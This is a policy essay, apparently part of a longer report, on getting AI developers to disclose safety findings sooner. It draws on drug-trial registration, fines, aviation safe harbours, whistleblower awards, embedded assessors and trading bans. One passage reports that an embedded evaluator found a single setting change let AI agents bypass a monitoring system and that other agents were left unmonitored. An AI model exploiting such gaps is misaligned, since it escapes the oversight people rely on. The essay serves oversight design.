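In the 1990s a predecessor of GlaxoSmithKline ran trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children and teenagers. In a 1998 internal document, the company called it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work in them. Its researchers published one of the trials, Study 329, in 2001 as evidence that the drug worked. Jon Jureidini, Leemon McHenry and Peter Mansfield later compared the article with the trial's original plan and found that, by the usual statistical standard, paroxetine did no better than a placebo on any of the eight outcomes the plan had named. The article reported other outcomes that the researchers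 had added later. Four of the 27 measures known to outsiders favoured the drug.

If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of 27 independent measures, it has a 75% chance of appearing to work on at least one. The measures in a real trial overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

New York State sued GlaxoSmithKline in June 2004. Two months later the company agreed to pay $2.5 million and publish summaries of its trials online. In September, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a new trial only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The US government's registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, grew from 13,153 trials to 22,714 between May and October 2005, as the journals' registration deadline passed.

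Registration commits researchers to their outcomes before they know which ones look good. It also lets outsiders see that a result exists or soon will, so a company that withholds a result can no longer pass for one that has none. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large, publicly funded American heart trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 published later, when registration had become standard. Other things also changed, including the quality of the ordinary care that new treatments were compared with, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

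A 2007 US law went further and required sponsors of many trials to post results within a year of finishing the main measurements. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre published a study of compliance in *The Lancet* in 2020. Of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities and other noncommercial sponsors. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any. The Food and Drug Administration sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021.

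A third of the trials in a public register were still missing their results, even though they had legal deadlines and named sponsors. Three researchers could count these trials using the register, but it has no record of the optional trials that companies decided not to start, such as the studies of side effects that Dranove and Jin had in mind.

### Registering AI evaluations before they run

AI developers could register their evaluations in the same way. Before each evaluation, the developer would record the exact model version, the task, the tools allowed, the number of attempts, the score that counts as dangerous and the date the result is due. A regulator could keep the details sealed for a time so that, for example, thieves couldn't learn of a possible crime from an entry about payment software.

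Suppose a model can break into the payment software on 30% of attempts. A run of ten attempts has a 3% chance of producing no successes. But if the developer makes 20 runs, there is a 44% chance that at least one will produce no successes and make the model look safe. The developer could then publish only that run. With a register, readers would see that the results of the other 19 were missing.

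Registration doesn't require anyone to test, so a developer worried about a risk can still choose not to look into it. A fixed list of minimum tests would address this, because every developer would have to run them whatever it suspected. Polinsky and Shavell note that if governments could control testing perfectly, a duty to disclose would clearly be best. But real rules are cruder. Polinsky and Shavell cite US requirements to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattresses for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. Similarly, a required test for payment software would not reveal problems in hospital software.

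Companies also adapt to what regulators measure. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that published death rates can lead hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, and a developer might similarly train its model to do well on the listed tests. If it could design its own tests, it might make them uninformative. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to settle on a simple pass or fail, and that a higher pass mark can make the results more informative and reduce spending on tests. A statement that a model stayed below a danger threshold is such a pass, and readers learn little from it unless they know how demanding the threshold was.

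Outsiders could choose some of the tests instead, since they have no reason to avoid testing for a weakness that the developer suspects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended third-party evaluations and legal protection for the evaluators. In practice, evaluators often have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the research firm Apollo each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Testers who wait until a model is on sale have more time, but its safeguards may then hide what it can do. Charnock and colleagues also want outsiders to keep access to the same version of a model after newer ones appear, so they can repeat a developer's tests and catch selective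 reporting.

AI evaluations differ from drug trials in several ways that matter for a register. A drug trial needs hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, so a company can hardly run one in secret and then register a repeat if it likes the result. A developer can do that with an AI evaluation in an evening, and an inspector would need the records of what ran on the developer's computers to find the unregistered run. Developers also run far too many tests to register them all, as Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs suggests, so a register would have to focus on those that inform decisions about releasing or restricting a model. A one-year deadline for results would be useless because the model might have been replaced by then.

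Agreeing on what to measure is harder still. Heart researchers can count deaths and heart attacks, but Bommasani and colleagues write that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. Even a simple choice such as the number of attempts can reverse a result. A model that breaks into a system on 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and is almost certain to succeed in 1,000. A developer could honestly register a ten-attempt test and report a pass, even though a thief with a modest budget could make 1,000 attempts.

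Low costs make AI results easier to check. Repeating a drug trial can take years, while an outsider with the same model, tools and instructions could repeat a registered evaluation within days. But cheap tests won't persuade a developer to look for something it would rather not know. In the example, a worried developer whose untested product sells for 60 would expect to get only 36 after testing it, even if the test were free.

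## Which incentives would bring findings out sooner?

A developer that profits from delay will publish promptly only if it expects to lose more by waiting than it gains. It may never get caught, so the penalty has to exceed the gain from delay divided by the chance of getting caught. In the payment example, selling a 5% stake before the finding comes out gains the existing owners $200 million. If the authorities catch one such case in ten, the penalty must exceed $2 billion.

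Existing AI fines are far smaller. At those odds, California's maximum of $1 million would deter a delay worth up to $100,000, and New York's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations would deter one worth up to $300,000. The European Union's limit of 3% of annual revenue reaches $2 billion only for a company with revenue of about $67 billion. For the developer in the example, the limit is €15 million, which would deter a delay worth up to €1.5 million.

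The one-in-ten chance is an assumption. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that about a third of frauds at large US companies are detected, and at that rate a $600 million penalty would be enough. Nobody has a similar estimate for safety findings. But the calculation shows that lawmakers can make concealment easier to detect, make it less profitable, or make disclosure cheaper, rather than rely on enormous fines alone.

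### Fines that grow with each day of delay

Once a developer has missed the deadline, a fixed fine gives it no further reason to publish, because it owes the same amount whether it publishes in week three or week twelve. A fine that grows each week keeps adding to that reason. In the payment example, each week of delay preserves $5 million of sales, so if the developer has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the fine has to grow by more than $50 million a week.

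However, a growing fine can discourage a developer that regrets its silence from coming forward. At $60 million a week, it would owe $360 million if it came forward in week six. If it stayed silent until week twelve, it would have a one-in-ten chance of owing $720 million, an expected cost of $72 million. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that the law can remove this incentive to stay silent by charging people who come forward about as much as the expected fine for staying silent.

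If a developer that comes forward pays $5.5 million for each week of delay, it would owe $33 million in week six. Staying silent for another six weeks would preserve $30 million of sales but bring an expected fine of $72 million, so coming forward is the better choice. Publishing at the start would have been better still, because the first six weeks of silence brought in only $30 million.

The European Commission has used daily fines to force the disclosure of technical information. In 2004 it ordered Microsoft to give competitors the information they needed to make their software work with Windows. It later fined the company €1.5 million a day for 187 days, or €280.5 million, but didn't consider it fully compliant until October 2007. Even a large daily fine may therefore work slowly on a very profitable company. The Commission also knew what Microsoft was withholding, but a regulator looking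 for hidden safety findings would not.

Heavy fines can also lead companies to report everything. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem for banks, which must report suspected money laundering. A bank that fears being fined for missing a criminal will report harmless customers too, and the authorities can't find the useful reports among the rest. A narrow definition of what developers must report would help, as would a short first notice that officials can sort quickly.

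A company's shareholders pay its fines, including the shareholders it misled. The new investors in the payment example own 5% of the company, so they would bear $100 million of a $2 billion fine on top of what they overpaid. Taking back bonuses from the managers who chose to wait would spare these investors, though the bonuses are unlikely to add up to $2 billion.

### Safe harbours for early reports

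Aviation regulators sometimes waive the punishment instead of just reducing it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier for much the same reason. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such mistakes, but many didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned. The FAA normally waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reports within ten days. It doesn't waive them for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or for pilots it has found in violation in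 the previous five years.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received about two million reports, which is good evidence that pilots will describe their own mistakes if they feel safe doing so. No one knows how many crashes the system has prevented, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades.

Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* named NASA's system as a model for AI. They wanted a trusted body outside both government and industry to collect reports, and thought safe harbours could lead people to disclose dangers before anyone had a fix. They also favoured tiered disclosure, in which the level of detail could depend on a recipient's security clearance or legal role. A developer could then warn officials early without telling criminals how to exploit the danger. These are the views of 22 experts, not trial results, but they fit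 the theory that people report sooner when they have less to lose by reporting.

A pilot mostly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can remove that fear, but an AI developer may be much more afraid of losing customers. Waiving the developer's fine would not protect the $60 million of sales in the payment example, just as the chemical-reporting amnesty left DuPont's other liabilities in place. A safe harbour also gives developers little reason to report unless it waives a serious penalty. It should work best for near misses and weak safeguards, where embarrassment and legal trouble are the main deterrents to reporting.

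A developer might file a vague report to gain immunity and then do nothing. A safe harbour could prevent this by requiring the developer to warn whoever is in danger, hand over its evidence and fix the problem by an agreed date. Critics may still object that a safe harbour forgives carelessness. The FAA's exclusions are a reasonable answer, because they leave deliberate and repeated violations punishable.

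### Protecting and paying people who report

A safe harbour doesn't help if managers have decided to keep quiet, but their staff may still be willing to talk. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so money may not explain the whole gap.

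The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. A similar scheme for AI would depend on larger fines. California's maximum fine of $1 million wouldn't meet the SEC's threshold, and New York's maximum of $3 million would yield an award of at most $900,000. That may not tempt a researcher who could lose shares worth several million dollars, whereas 10% of a $2 billion fine would be $200 million.

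Awards could also give employees a new reason to delay reporting. If a fine grows by $60 million a week, an employee who expects 10% of it gains $6 million for each week she waits. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and the risk that a colleague will report first also discourages waiting. A fixed award for the first useful report would remove this reason to wait.

Protection matters even without awards. A 2016 US law lets people confidentially give trade secrets to officials or a lawyer when reporting a suspected violation of law. It doesn't clearly help someone who knows of a danger that the company can legally keep secret, as in much of the payment example. California's law covers some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but an employee worried about a smaller threat may have no safe way to warn anyone outside the company.

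Companies may respond to whistleblower laws by telling fewer employees about findings, which would slow safety work. A government office that takes confidential reports reduces that temptation, because staff can warn of a danger without publishing the company's secrets.

### Assessors inside the company

An outside assessor based at the company has the job of reporting findings, whereas an employee who reports one may risk their career. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving such assessors ongoing, employee-like access, which Nolan (2026) reported on September 12 in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The assessors would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic's safety documents already ran to hundreds of pages, but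 Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would also let a developer redact information that is commercially sensitive, security-sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. In the payment example, the developer could remove the attack code and the training method but not the fact that its model can break into payment software.

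Other arrangements have given developers more control. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a narrower exercise, in which METR read Anthropic's unredacted report and judged what the company had removed from the public version. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

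Even Amodei's limit would let developers withhold a lot, because much of what happens inside an AI company is commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave that reason in November when it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Embedded Assessments* therefore recommends that evaluators keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affect their conclusions. It also warns against clauses that let a developer block a report entirely. Outside testing doesn't guarantee publication either. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini and gave Google a confidential report, but no safety score was published.

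The main advantage of working inside a company is that assessors can find things nobody would have told them. During METR's first assessment at Anthropic, its evaluator found that changing a single setting let AI agents bypass the monitoring system. Another flaw had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of hearing about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. If assessors raised the chance of catching a hidden finding from one in ten to one in two, the penalty needed in the payment example would fall from $2 billion to $400 million.

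Developers can still hide things from on-site assessors. Staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. A developer that chooses when to invite assessors may invite them when it expects good results, which is one reason *Embedded Assessments* recommends continuous access. It also recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, but a quarter is slightly longer than the twelve weeks of silence in the payment example, so urgent findings would need a faster route.

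Other industries have long had resident inspectors. US regulators station at least two at every nuclear plant and keep staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. American slaughterhouses can't process animals for human food without a federal inspector present. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. JPMorgan's history supports this. In 2012 the bank lost some $6 billion on derivatives despite having about 65 examiners on site, partly because it hadn't given them all the relevant data. It later paid about $920 million in penalties.

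AI assessors currently have no such power behind them. *Embedded Assessments* proposes that they take unresolved concerns to a senior manager, then to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government, but admits the last step may be hard to arrange while participation is voluntary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation in November. Such a law would answer much of Karpf's objection if it included penalties.

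Money is the other threat to independence. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made its proposals.

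Good evidence supports pooled funding. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the central fund alone may not explain the improvement. AI developers could copy the whole arrangement, although there are far fewer qualified AI evaluators to assign.

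### Prizes for methods and credit for failures

An alignment method usually needs a different incentive, because the developer has to create it before anyone can ask for it. The method described earlier costs $20 million but saves its developer only $10 million, so a $15 million reward for publishing it would leave the developer $5 million ahead.

Shavell and van Ypersele, in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, compare government rewards with patents. Patents don't solve either of the problems Arrow described, because the monopoly price deters some users and the patent holder still captures only part of the invention's value. With a reward, anyone can use the invention at once. But the government has to set the reward without knowing the invention's exact value, so it may pay too much for a minor idea and too little for a major one.

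In their model, letting inventors choose between a patent and a reward works better than offering only patents. Those who choose the reward give up their monopoly, and the government can keep the reward low enough not to encourage wasteful research. An AI developer's usual alternative to a reward is secrecy. If keeping a method secret gives it a lead worth $30 million, it will refuse a $15 million reward. Rewards would therefore mostly attract methods that prevent harm without making a model more useful to customers.

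John Stuart Mill preferred patents because the market, rather than an official, determined the size of the reward. Governments have nevertheless paid rewards, including £30,000 that the British Parliament gave Edward Jenner for his smallpox vaccine. Shavell and van Ypersele suggest basing payments on sales, which give the government some information about an invention's value. A free alignment method has no sales, so a government could instead pay $1.5 million for each developer that adopts it. Developers might then pretend to adopt each other's methods, so someone would have to verify that they were using them.

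Publication credit is cheaper and can also bring out failures. Some journals accept a study before the researchers know its result, if the question and method are good. Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of such studies in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many failures don't appear in ordinary journals. An AI journal could accept tests of monitoring techniques this way, though a company could still forbid its staff to submit them.

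Paying a developer to report a dangerous ability in its own model would be a mistake, because the developer might make money by creating the danger. A bounty for outsiders avoids that problem.

### Will customers pay for safety?

Customers might reward safer developers without government help. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. The firms then negotiate their fees, decide whether to add their own safety training, and compete for customers. If the model gives harmful advice, the firm using it bears the cost. More safety training makes harmful advice rarer, but with diminishing returns.

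In the model, competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the provider may spend too little. Suppose it could spend $10 million on training that would save ten firms $2 million each. If its bargaining power lets it capture 40% of the savings through subscription fees, it would recover only $8 million, so it doesn't do the training. The firms would collectively be better off covering the $2 million shortfall, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

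Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard doesn't reduce total safety investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Higher fines for accidents increase investment but reduce profits. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, at public expense. These results assume perfect enforcement and similar firms. They cover everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

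Tsoy's model is about investing in safety, not disclosing findings. In it, the firms know how much the provider has spent on safety before they negotiate. In reality, a provider could hide a bad test result and charge as much as a safer competitor. Customers can reward safety in the way Tsoy describes only if they can find out which AI models are safe.

Competition for recruits may also push developers to publish. Amodei says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. If researchers prefer employers that let them publish, a secretive developer could lose staff.

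### Sharing findings with competitors

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such an agreement could lead a developer to tell its competitors about findings it would not make public.

Each member still has a reason to hold back. Suppose ten developers each have a finding that would cost them $2 million to share and save each of the other nine $1 million. If everyone shares, each developer gains $9 million and gives up $2 million, for a net gain of $7 million. But a developer that keeps its own finding secret while receiving the other nine gains $9 million. The Forum could exclude members that don't contribute, but it would need assessors to identify those holding back.

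The nuclear industry has a stronger version of this arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons among them. It keeps its ratings private, but the industry's insurer uses them when setting premiums, so a poor rating costs an operator money. Operators also knew that another serious accident could turn the public against every plant. AI developers have a similar shared interest, since an accident at one company can lead to investigations of all of them.

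Sharing warnings only among competitors leaves out the people at risk. It could also help companies coordinate their prices or release dates. Giving a regulator a copy of every warning and limiting the exchange to safety information would reduce both problems.

### No trading during an embargo

Telling competitors, assessors and officials about a finding before publication also gives more people a chance to trade on it. EU law requires listed companies to keep insider lists, which record who has inside information, why they have it and when they received it. An AI developer could keep a similar list for every serious finding and include outside reviewers on it. If someone bet against an affected payment company before the finding was published, investigators would know whom to question.

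The list should come with a ban on trading any security, token or event contract that the finding could affect. In a survey of 626 US companies published in 2000, Carr Bettis, Jeffrey Coles and Michael Lemmon found that 78% barred insiders from trading company shares during certain periods. Insiders traded less during those periods.

The company itself should also be unable to sell shares to buyers who don't know about the finding. In the payment example, this would remove the $200 million gain from the share sale and leave the $60 million of extra sales. The penalty would then have to exceed $600 million if the chance of getting caught were one in ten, or $120 million if it were one in two.

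A trading ban can give employees who want to sell their shares a reason to push for early publication, even if the shops don't yet have a repair. A fixed publication date would protect the shops from that pressure. Managers who want to keep trading might also avoid learning about bad results, so the ban needs to cover people who could easily have asked about them.

A busy developer may always have some unpublished finding, so a ban on all trading might never end. The developer could instead keep a list of restricted securities for each finding and let staff sell their own company's shares through preset plans. The list would need to stay confidential because publishing it would alert the market.

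### Matching the measure to the finding

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability should quickly warn the people who can reduce the harm, and withhold the details until they have done so. An alignment method does the most good when every developer can read all of it, and a penalty can't force anyone to invent one.

| Measure | Findings it suits best | Where it works poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Fines that grow with delay | Dangerous-capability results and incidents that the developer has confirmed | Unclear early results, which companies may report in huge numbers |
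| Safe harbours | Near misses, minor incidents and safeguard weaknesses | Dangerous abilities that would cost the developer many customers |
| Whistleblower protection and awards | Serious dangers that managers have decided to hide | Problems that nobody at the company has noticed |
| Embedded assessors | Safeguard weaknesses and unwanted behaviour during training | Urgent dangers, if assessors can report only once a quarter |
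| Prizes and publication credit | Alignment methods and failed experiments | Dangerous abilities in the developer's own model |
| Sharing among competitors | Flaws in safeguards or monitoring techniques that several developers use | Dangers to people outside the industry |
| Trading bans and insider lists | Any finding under embargo that could move a price | Findings with little effect on any price |
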